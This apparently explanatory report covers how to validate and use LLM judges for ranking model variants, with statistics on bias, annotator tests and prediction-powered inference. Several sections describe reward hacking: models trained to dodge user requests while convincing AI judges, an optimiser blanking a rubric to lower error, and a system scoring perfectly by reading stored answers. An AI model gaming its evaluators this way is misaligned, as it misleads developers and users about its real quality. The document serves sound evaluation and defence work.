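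Testing whether a judge is biased towards its own model family requires a comparison with people, because that family's responses may simply be better. Suppose people prefer the family's response in 50% of 400 pairs and the judge prefers it in 58%. If the judge and the people disagree on 30% of the pairs, the standard error of this eight-point gap is about 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Repeating the test with a judge from another family would help to confirm that the gap comes from this bias. When all the variants come from the same base model, the bias should mostly cancel out, but it could still favour a variant trained on the judge's own responses.

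### Ranking variants and choosing responses

A judge can rank variants correctly even if it often chooses the wrong response. Suppose one variant gives the better response to 60% of prompts, and a judge picks the better response 60% of the time, with errors that favour neither variant. The better variant will win 52% of comparisons, so over 10,000 prompts the judge will almost certainly rank it first. If the same judge picked the best of four responses to each prompt, it would achieve only about 31% of a perfect judge's gain. A developer who wants to use a judge for best-of-n therefore has to test it on choices between responses to the same prompt, as Landesberg did with GPT-5.

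Conversely, a judge may be right about most individual answers and still put the models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly. Models A and B both get all of those right, but A gets half of the others right and B gets three quarters. B is more accurate, at 95% to A's 90%, but the judge scores A at 90% and B at 85% because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer is wrong.

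| Model | True score | Score given by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 85% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 80% |

If a judge marks answers against its own, a model loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking differed greatly from the true one, although Llama was right 79% of the time. They also calculate the worst case for a judge that agrees with the truth on a fraction r of items for every model. The developer can then be sure of the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement.

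Benchmarks for reward models have a similar problem. They typically measure how often a judge scores the preferred response above the rejected one on a fixed set of pairs. This can help a developer shortlist judges, but it is weak evidence about how well training will go, because it doesn't show how soon over-optimisation will set in. A more direct test is to run a small amount of selection or training with each shortlisted judge and have people compare the results.

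### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these measurements says how good is good enough. Calderon and colleagues proposed a test with a definite pass mark, based on whether the judge represents a group of people as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three people and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the person left out.
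3. Count the items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and those on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Equal results count for both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share of items is greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat this for each person and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins at least half of them.

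The margin is there because people cost more than an AI judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

For example, suppose that on 100 pairs the judge is closer to the remaining people on 15, the person left out is closer on 20, and they do equally well on 65. The judge then does at least as well as the person on 80% of pairs, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The judge wins with the margin of 0.2 used for experts (t = −2.5) but not with the margin of 0.1 used for crowdworkers (t = −0.8), so the same results would justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker. Because a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it replaces, a developer who needs expert accuracy should choose a smaller margin.

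With a margin of 0.2, the best judge began to pass with fewer than 100 items on most tasks, and with fewer than 50 on half of the tasks. A margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150 items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, depending on the task.

### AltRA-Test

The first test compares the judge with particular people, so each of them has to label a good number of items. That is impractical when thousands of users each supply a few rankings. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, describe a version that needs several labels for each item but doesn't need to know who gave them:

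1. From the N labelled items, draw N at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw three human labels for each item. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three, chosen at random, with the judge's label.
3. Measure agreement within each panel using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.
4. Subtract the human panel's agreement from the mixed panel's, and add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − the human panel's agreement).
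5. Repeat these steps many times (Omar and colleagues used 300). The judge passes if the result is positive in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Suppose the human panel's agreement is 0.40, which for a balanced choice between two responses means that people agree 70% of the time. With a margin of 0.06, the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above about 0.34. The judge is in two of the mixed panel's three pairs, so its own agreement with people could be as low as about 0.31. If everyone's mistakes are independent, a judge that is right about 75% of the time could reach that level, compared with 82% for the people. With enough items, a judge slightly better than this would pass despite being less accurate than a person.

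This is less of a problem with small samples, because uncertainty makes the test harder to pass. In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the right answers, when a judge was more accurate than the people, it passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 100.

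The margin grows as people disagree more, so a judge that labels at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also note that no test of this kind can detect mistakes that the judge and the people share.

### Which judges pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten tasks. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, which may have been hard to pass because the data contained only 120 items with about two expert labels each.

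Omar and colleagues tested 18 newer judges on 20 tasks involving text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and task, or 35%. This rose to 47% when each judge used the prompting method that suited it best, though choosing the method on the same items used for the test inflates this figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 tasks.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the judge. Every judge, including models with only a few billion parameters, passed at labelling restaurant reviews, but none passed at labelling persuasion, loneliness or hate speech. On the persuasion task, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the panel's agreement from 0.31 to 0.06. On MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot responses, the same replacement raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. On most tasks that involved preferences between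 generated outputs, such as images or speech, agreement among the human labellers was below 0.2, which is so low that passing the test means little.

The test can be checked on one task, labelling small photographs, because the correct labels are known. People labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompting method that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works in the easiest case, when people are mostly right.

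A judge that passes overall may still represent some people badly. Four judges passed against the whole pool of raters on a set of chatbot safety ratings, but when Omar and colleagues tested them against each of 13 demographic groups, only one passed every time. The other three all failed with Latinx raters. A developer whose users want different things should run the test separately for each large group.

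Some judges give scores close to people's but rank responses badly. One measure leaves out one person's score and checks how often the judge's score is at least as close to the other people's scores as the left-out score is. On SummEval, Mistral, a small open model, did best of six judges on this measure, at 62%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. But the correlation between Mistral's scores and people's was only 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some scores being much more common than others. If most summaries deserve a 5, a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 will usually be close to the human score, but it can't tell which of two summaries is better. The reference set for a judge that will choose between responses should therefore consist of choices rather than single scores.

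Better prompting can help. No judge passed on SummEval with instructions alone. Calderon and colleagues then added four examples with human scores to the prompt, which brought the judges' scores closer to the range that people used. With these examples, two judges won more than half of the comparisons on average.

### Correcting a judge's win rate

A developer doesn't have to choose between trusting a judge and ignoring it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge on many items and a small set of human labels to correct its average error. Count a verdict as 1 if the new variant wins and 0 if it loses. The corrected win rate is

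judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled set.

Suppose the judge prefers the new variant in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On a separate 400 comparisons that people have also labelled, the judge prefers it in 61% and people prefer it in 56%. The judge's win rate is five points too high, so the corrected win rate is 57%.

The correction removes the bias on average, whatever kind of errors the judge makes, provided the labelled items are a random sample of the same comparisons. It doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for its variance, which can be written as

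p(1 − p)/N + (D − b²)/n.

Here p is the judge's win rate, N is the number of items that only the judge has labelled, D is the share of items on which the judge and people disagree, b is the judge's bias, and n is the number of human labels. If the developer uses only the human labels, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, where θ is the true win rate.

With 400 human labels and a true win rate of 57%, the labels alone give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with people on 25% of items, the corrected estimate is very slightly less precise than the labels alone, despite using 10,000 extra verdicts from the judge. If it disagrees on only 10% of items, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, which would otherwise take about 2.3 times as many human labels. The judge overestimates the win rate by five points in both cases, so its bias alone doesn't show how useful it is.

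A tuned version of the correction gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

human average on the labelled set + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With 25% disagreement, the best λ in this example is about 0.48, which gives a win rate of 56.5%. The table shows how many human labels you would need without the judge to match the precision of 400 labels combined with it.

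| Judge and people disagree on | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of items | 380 labels | 520 labels |
| 10% of items | 920 labels | 1,030 labels |

With a well-chosen λ, the tuned correction is at least as precise as the human labels alone, so there is little reason to use the simple correction.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the tuned version to search engines at Amazon. On a public benchmark, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements to 30 human-labelled queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which is like having nearly 50 human-labelled queries. Using 3,000 AI-judged queries worked almost as well as using 60,000, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the human labels.

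Divekar then used 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgements to rank three versions of a working search system. The AI judgements could not separate the versions until they were corrected, when they gave an order that an A/B test later confirmed. The best version raised daily sales by about 4%. People supplied the labels in two hours. Judging whether a search result is relevant is probably easier than ranking two long answers, so a chatbot developer may gain less.

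### Labels from another variant

Reusing human labels from an earlier round can make PPI give the wrong answer, even if the judge behaves exactly as before. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of a variant's wins and 70% of its losses. If the variant truly wins 50% of the time, the judge's labels give a win rate of 60%, which is 10 points too high. If a later variant truly wins 70% of the time, they give 72%, which is only two points too high. Subtracting the old 10 points would give 62% and miss 8 points of the 20-point improvement.

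Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that avoids this. If q₁ is the share of wins that the judge recognises and q₀ is the share of losses, the true win rate is

(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 70%. Chen and colleagues prove that this correction gives a less precise estimate, with higher variance, than PPI when the labels do come from the same comparisons. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on old Chatbot Arena comparisons, none made the corrected estimate more precise than using the same number of human labels directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did make the estimate more precise.

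Lee and colleagues' correction also depends on q₀ and q₁ staying the same, which they may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to difficult biology questions. He measured each judge's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. One judge scored 0.53 on answers from a Qwen model but 0.18 on answers from a Gemma model. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.18 it multiplies any error in the other figures by more than five. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

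It's safest to collect new human labels for each variant that might win the round. If the developer wants to reuse labels, Fiedler recommends first checking whether the judge's quality differs between models' answers. That check requires labels for each model, so reusing labels saves less. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can allow them to differ between groups of responses.

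### The most that a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels any correction could save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, a judge with unlimited verdicts is worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many human labels. They prove that no unbiased method can do better, so a cleverer formula than tuned PPI would not help.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half of the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels.

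A judge with high agreement can still be worth little. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that approved every answer would be 90% accurate but provide no information. A much better judge with the same accuracy would reject every wrong answer and one in nine correct answers, so half of its rejections would still be mistakes. Its ρ² would be 0.44, which means that using it would help at most as much as having 1.8 times as many labels.

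The theorem assumes that verdicts are simply right or wrong and that the developer picks the items for human labelling at random. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, though only for PPI. Under their limit for better judges, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could be worth up to four times as many labels. A judge can therefore save many labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a much weaker one.

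In their experiments, judges rarely achieved even a twofold gain. On MMLU, judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 as a judge stayed below two for every model it evaluated. Earlier studies of PPI that they review also found gains below a factor of two, and rarely above 1.5.

When two variants compete, "success" in the theorem's condition means a variant's win rate. This is near 50% when the variants are close, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem doesn't rule out the factor of 2.3 in the earlier example. If the variants are equally good and the judge's errors favour neither, ρ is 2g − 1, where g is the share of comparisons on which the judge and people agree. The general limit still applies, so the judge can save more than half of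 the labels only if g is above about 85%.

Disagreement among human rankers often limits how many labels an AI judge can save. If two rankers agree 70% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with a ranker only 82% of the time. It could save at most 40% of the human labels needed to estimate how often rankers prefer the new variant. A developer who would otherwise need 780 human comparisons to detect a 55% win rate would still need about 470.

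## Handing evaluation to an AI judge and keeping it valid

Even with a perfect judge, the developer would need hundreds of human comparisons to measure how often rankers prefer a new variant. She can save more comparisons by choosing carefully which decisions to give the judge. The safest are those where a mistake does little harm or people will soon correct it.

### Which decisions to hand over first

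The table runs from the least risky decision to the most risky.

| Decision | What happens if the judge is wrong | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting candidates | A good candidate drops out | Rank the survivors and a sample of the discards |
| Provisional scores | A variant has the wrong rank for a while | Vote until their votes replace the score |
| Training signal | The next generation repeats the mistake | Compare each new variant with the old one |
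| Release | Users get a worse or harmful model | Decide, with the judge's scores as advice |

Shortlisting is the first task to hand over because the judge only has to avoid discarding the best candidates. People should also rank some of the discards to check whether the judge is rejecting good ones. A wrong provisional score may mislead people for a few days but doesn't change any model, whereas a mistake in training can spread unnoticed to the next generation's responses. The developer can undo a training mistake by returning to an older checkpoint, but she can't undo bad advice that users of a released model have already followed.

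A judge's success at one of these decisions is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. For example, a judge that has shortlisted variants well for ten generations has not been tested on the outputs of a model trained to score well with it.

### Arena's AutoEval

Arena handed over provisional scores on 30 July 2026, when it introduced AutoEval to rate new models while human votes accumulate. People need days to produce a ranking, and AutoEval needs less than an hour. It uses a reward model trained on millions of users' votes. According to Arena, this model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5 do when they act as judges. AutoEval rates a new model in four steps:

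1. Sample real prompts from Arena's live comparisons, each with a response that another model gave.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both responses with the reward model, and convert the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of one point counts as 0.73 of a vote.
4. Combine these fractional votes with the human votes on the other models, and calculate the new model's score in the usual way.

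To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation with the scores from human votes was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores were well within the margins of error of the human ones. Testing on later models is much more convincing than testing on held-out votes about models already in the training data. But this test covers only a few months of progress, and a high correlation is easier to reach when the models' scores differ widely. If the scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, a correlation of 0.98 still allows typical errors of about 10 points.

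Accuracy broken down by the gap between two models' scores is more useful to a developer. Among more than 40 test models, AutoEval always picked the better of two when their scores differed by more than 15 points, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 52%. It was right over 90% of the time when they differed by more than 10 points. That figure includes the pairs more than 15 points apart, so if those made up four fifths of the pairs counted, AutoEval could reach 90% while doing no better than chance on gaps between 10 and 15.

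Arena treats models within five points of each other as undecided, because the margins of error on their human scores overlap. Confirming a five-point lead would take about 38,000 direct comparisons. A reward model could supply that many artificial votes cheaply, but they would only measure its own preference more precisely. If it slightly overrates one model's style, adding votes won't remove the error. AutoEval could therefore detect a generation that wins 55% of its comparisons, a 35-point lead, but it can't select the small improvements that Stockfish's developers collect.

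Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted. The reward model learned from past votes, but Arena says users' preferences change and differences between models become subtler as models improve. Arena recommends using AutoEval to choose the most promising models from a large pool before a full human evaluation.

Arena reports all of these figures itself and has a commercial interest in them. Its evaluation customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in The Information. Outsiders can check the claims by recording each AutoEval score and comparing it with the human score that replaces it.

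### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Training increases the share of responses that the judge overrates, so judging errors that are too rare to matter in a test can later determine which variants win.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges as measures and as targets. The AI model gpt-oss-120b stood in for people, much as the gold model did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some scored directly, and others reasoned in writing first. On a fixed test of 738 examples, the two kinds differed only slightly after training.

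The difference was large when the researchers trained chat models against these judges. As models trained against the direct judges scored higher with those judges, their scores from the stand-in eventually fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored very well with both those judges and the stand-in.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the models had succeeded by avoiding the user's request and convincing AI judges that this was correct. The trick worked even though the stand-in's instructions included a rule against responses designed to earn high scores. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models. People reading a few dozen of the winning responses would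 probably have noticed that they avoided the request.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) looks for a way to predict such failures. The researchers trained models for 300 steps with an AI judge as the only reward, and counted how many wrong answers of each type the judge accepted. A measure called exposure, recorded before training, predicted which errors the models would exploit. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.595 higher than the judge's accuracy on a fixed test did, so accuracy scored at most 0.405, which is worse than guessing.

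A judge's weakness matters only if the model produces responses that trigger it. In one run against a judge with a known weakness, the model produced five such responses in 76,800 attempts and did not go on to exploit the weakness. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of one type of wrong answer, which the model gives once in 100,000 attempts, and 20% of another type, which it gives once in ten. The second weakness is more dangerous, since the judge would wrongly reward one response in 50 because of it. A later variant may give the rare type more often, so the developer should re-estimate these rates whenever the model changes.

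A training signal also has to distinguish between the responses it scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI judges marked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 10. With the stronger of two judges, the 0-to-10 scores were less accurate in all four settings, yet they produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Training compared eight responses to the same question, and the model learned nothing when all eight got the same score, which happened less often with the 0-to-10 scores. The gains were small, and AI models supplied both the labels treated as correct and the trained models' final marks, so people might not have preferred the same models.

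Optimising a prompt can exploit errors in the evaluation, just as training a model can. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to reference ratings. The program once replaced the whole marking scheme with a meaningless placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because most reference ratings were near the middle. The program therefore kept the new instructions. In another case, a system got a perfect score by reading stored answers, when its real success rate was 68%. Wahi concludes that optimisation exploits errors in the evaluation instead of averaging them out. His evidence is a set of cases from his own work, which can show that these failures happen but not how often.

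### Training on AI feedback

Developers have trained models on AI feedback since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. A model criticised and rewrote its own responses according to a written list of principles. An AI judge then used the principles to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In self-rewarding models, introduced in 2024, the same model wrote responses and scored them. It was then trained on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and the resulting model did both jobs in the next round.

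The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one explanation for how a model can learn from its own judgments. This explanation, called sharpening, is that training makes the model more likely to give good answers that it could already produce.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It is right 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its average accuracy is 54%. A developer samples many answers to each question, rewards whichever answer is more common, and trains until the model always gives it. Accuracy rises to 70% without any outside information. But the model now always gets the other 30 questions wrong, and further rounds can't correct it because it never produces the right answers to them.

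This example includes both the gain and the stall. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) explains mathematically why a closed loop can't add information on its own. The overview cites a related proof that the accuracy of whatever checks the answers limits how far a model can improve. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* also describes earlier work in which models answered correctly on the first attempt more often, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

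Longer training can make a model worse. The overview reports that rewarding the majority answer at first improved both a model and the supervision it gave itself, but prolonged training led to sudden collapse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes cases in which models learned to ignore the prompt and give a fixed answer, which wins every majority vote because all the samples agree. In the study's own experiments, performance could rise and then fall even on the tasks used for training, so it isn't enough for a developer to test only for lost skills on other tasks.

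A loop has more room to improve when the judge has information that the model lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge saw a source passage and a marking scheme, while the model saw only the question. The model's scores rose on new questions as well as the training questions, so it probably hadn't just memorised answers. But the same judge marked both sets, so the model could have learned to write answers that this judge scored highly, whether or not they were better. The researchers acknowledge that they had not yet measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges.

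Human votes can settle this doubt. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained image generators on rewards from five million human votes and from explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live leaderboard, where users vote on new images. So the training had made its images more appealing to users, which is stronger evidence than a higher score from the judge used in training. The votes don't show whether the images are better in ways that voters overlook.

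### Errors that judges and variants share

A judge that resembles the variants is likely to miss their mistakes. Suppose a variant gets 20% of questions wrong, and the judge accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers. If the variant's errors are no harder to spot than theirs, 4% of all its answers will be wrong answers that the judge accepts. But if the judge and the variant learned the same misconceptions, and the judge accepts 70% of the variant's errors, the figure is 14%. Testing the judge on other models' answers would not reveal the difference.

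Training a model on a judge's choices can make it more like the judge. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour models trained on data from models related to the judge, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously identified biases. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses.

The size of this bias is uncertain. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in common ways of measuring self-preference, and estimate that correcting it could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. A judge may choose its own response for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. But if the judge and the variant share a misconception, it does the developer the same harm whether or not the judge recognises its own style.

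Using several judges seems an obvious remedy, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven families. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. By the formula, five such judges are worth just under two, and no number of them is worth more than about 2.6.

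The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people rejected. But when Kohli tested the judges on preferences between responses, the nine again provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

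*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that copies of one model, differing only in the random seed used in training, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 as judges, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, two copies are worth about 1.45 independent judges, and two different models about 1.6. According to the study, votes also aren't all independent evidence. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses, a statistical test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent can report a difference that isn't there.

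Adding judges may help more when each one scores a different quality. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) gave ten judges separate criteria, such as truthfulness and clarity. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in preference scores, a simple average of all ten explained 50%, and a trained combination explained 58%. But the preferences came from AI models playing characters such as a child or a professor, so the combination may predict real people's preferences less well. It also can't correct an error that all ten judges make.

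### Judges that inspect or run the work

A judge can also fail because it lacks the necessary evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that was asked about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

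The researchers tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. On a collection of claims with known source texts, where guessing would score 50%, the judges' accuracy was 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it, so the worst judge with the source did far better than the best one without it. More material did not always help. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision that the source article had added, perhaps because the judge penalised summaries that were correct but differed from the reference. In a separate test, the judge found almost as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with all of it.

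Kumar and colleagues then had a model revise its responses using the judge's feedback. At first the responses met 84% of the constraints in their instructions. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%, and the loss grew with each round. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised the figure to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of failures raised it to 90%. The researchers work for a company, Hosho. Only 32 of their 81 tested predictions met the numerical targets they had set beforehand, so their measurements are more useful than the theory behind them.

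Some judging systems gather their own evidence. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents click and type on websites before a judge compared the sites. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted users' votes 65.6% of the time from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with a record of the agent using the site, but another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve.

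Running the work helped judges more when they had to decide whether a feature worked. On requirements for computer games, such as a character being able to stand on a platform, judges that played the game identified 71.1% of the broken features, compared with 63.0% for judges that only read the code. Both recognised over 90% of the working ones. The researchers then had a model repair these games and check its own repairs. It fixed 75.5% of the broken features within five attempts when it could play the games, compared with 55.4% when it could only read the code. A stronger AI model, rather than people, judged whether the repairs had succeeded.

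Chi and colleagues also trained a website-building model against a reward model that was given only records of a site in use. Compared with a model trained against a reward model that was given the code, it produced fewer sites that failed to build (11.5%, down from 18.7%) and 36% shorter code. Build failures can be measured without a judge's opinion, but the researchers used an AI judge to compare the sites' overall quality. Several of the researchers work at Arena, which supplied the data.

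These judges can fail in new ways, such as by clicking the wrong thing and blaming the website. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges that run their own checks and found uneven gains on preference tests. Checking is most likely to help when the decisive fact lies outside the text, for example in a cited source or in what a program does when it runs. It is less useful when two essays differ mainly in style.

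### A maintenance routine

The developer should collect about 300 new human-labelled comparisons in each generation, because earlier test results may not hold for the latest variants' responses. If the judge's accuracy on such comparisons falls from 80% to 70%, samples of this size will usually be enough to detect the drop. At three minutes per comparison, one person could label them in 15 hours, though collecting several labels for each would take more labelling time.

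She should also have people read a random sample of the responses the judge chose. If 1% contain a serious flaw, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. People should also read some of the highest-scoring responses, where training tends to concentrate the judge's errors. Evaluators of Liu and colleagues' models would have found the trick in those responses.

The developer should compare the judge's scores with those of another judge, from a different model family, that takes no part in training. As with Anthropic's two reward models, a widening gap between the scores is a reason to stop, but agreement is weaker evidence that training is going well. The developer should not use the outside judge to pick checkpoints, because after several generations she would be selecting for its errors too.

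The judge and the model it evaluates can both change between tests. If another company runs the judge, it may update the model without changing its name. The developer can check for this by keeping 200 old comparisons and having the judge repeat them in each generation. If many more verdicts change than in an ordinary repeat, the judge has changed. If the old verdicts stay the same but accuracy falls on new responses, the variants have probably changed in ways the judge can't evaluate well. A full retest makes sense in both cases, and also when a new variant comes from a different base model.

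Wahi recommends letting simple mechanical checks overrule the judge. If a program doesn't run or a required field is missing, the change fails regardless of the judge's score. In his system, no component can both propose a change and apply it, and a change that lowers the pass rate is sent back for repair or undone. He also plants test cases that no system can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. A warning appears when the pass rate rises on the cases used for improvement but not on cases kept aside. The warning is unreliable with small sets, and some of Wahi's had fewer than 20 cases, so a single case could move the pass rate by more than five percentage points.

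The developer should decide in advance which results will make her hand the choice of winners back to people. For the judge with 80% accuracy, she might do so if it scores below 75% on the 300 new labels. If its true accuracy is still 80%, it will score that low by chance about once in 65 generations. If its true accuracy has fallen to 70%, it will score that low 97% of the time. She should also hand the choice back if the judge reports a clear win for a new variant and human rankers don't confirm it. People then choose the winners until the judge passes again, and training restarts from the last variant they confirmed.

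### When people cannot judge the work

This routine needs people who can supply correct labels. When they can't, the developer has to test the judge against something else. People trust a chess engine's moves without understanding them because the engine wins games, and a few other kinds of work can be checked by their results in a similar way.

| Substitute for human labels | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
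|---|---|---|
| Tests of a program | Whether it works on the tested inputs | Inputs that nobody thought of |
| Formal proofs | Whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Experiments | Whether an idea worked under certain conditions | Whether it works elsewhere |
| Later outcomes | What happened after people used the answer | Whether the answer caused it |
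| Judging smaller parts | Whether each step or claim is correct | Whether the parts support the whole |

A slow or expensive check can test a fast judge. Suppose a judge compares thousands of pairs of research ideas that no person can rank reliably. The developer picks 100 pairs at random, records the judge's choices and tries both ideas in each pair. If the judge chose the better idea in 65 pairs, it is very probably better than chance, because random guessing would do this well less than once in 500 attempts. The developer can then use the judge on the remaining pairs, and repeat the experiment when new ideas start to look different from the ones tested. The test should include some of the judge's favourites, because those are the ideas that selection will produce.

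Splitting the work into parts lets people check some of it themselves. A reader who can't assess a long technical report may be able to check whether a cited study gives the figure attributed to it. You et al. describe a system that translates informal mathematical reasoning into simple formal statements, which other programs then check step by step. But small error rates add up. If a report makes 50 claims and the checker is 99% likely to be right about each, it has about a 40% chance of being wrong about at least one. The report may also reach a false conclusion by leaving something out, which checking the individual claims won't reveal.

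To see how well her methods work when the available rankers know too little, the developer can try them on work that only experts can judge. She builds and tests the judge with labels from ordinary rankers, then compares its verdicts with expert labels she had held back. She can also measure how the judge's accuracy changes with difficulty. If it is right on 95% of school problems, 88% of undergraduate problems and 76% of graduate problems, its accuracy is falling faster at each level, and there is little reason to trust it on research problems. Steady accuracy would be more encouraging, though it can't rule out a sudden drop on problems too hard for people to check.

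For some work, none of these substitutes is available in time. A 50-year plan for a country's economy has no test suite, and its results will come too late to correct the judge. The developer can still use a judge to point out contradictions in such plans or to discard the obviously weak ones. But she shouldn't train on its preferences, because the plans would look better to the judge in every generation and nobody could check whether they were actually better.
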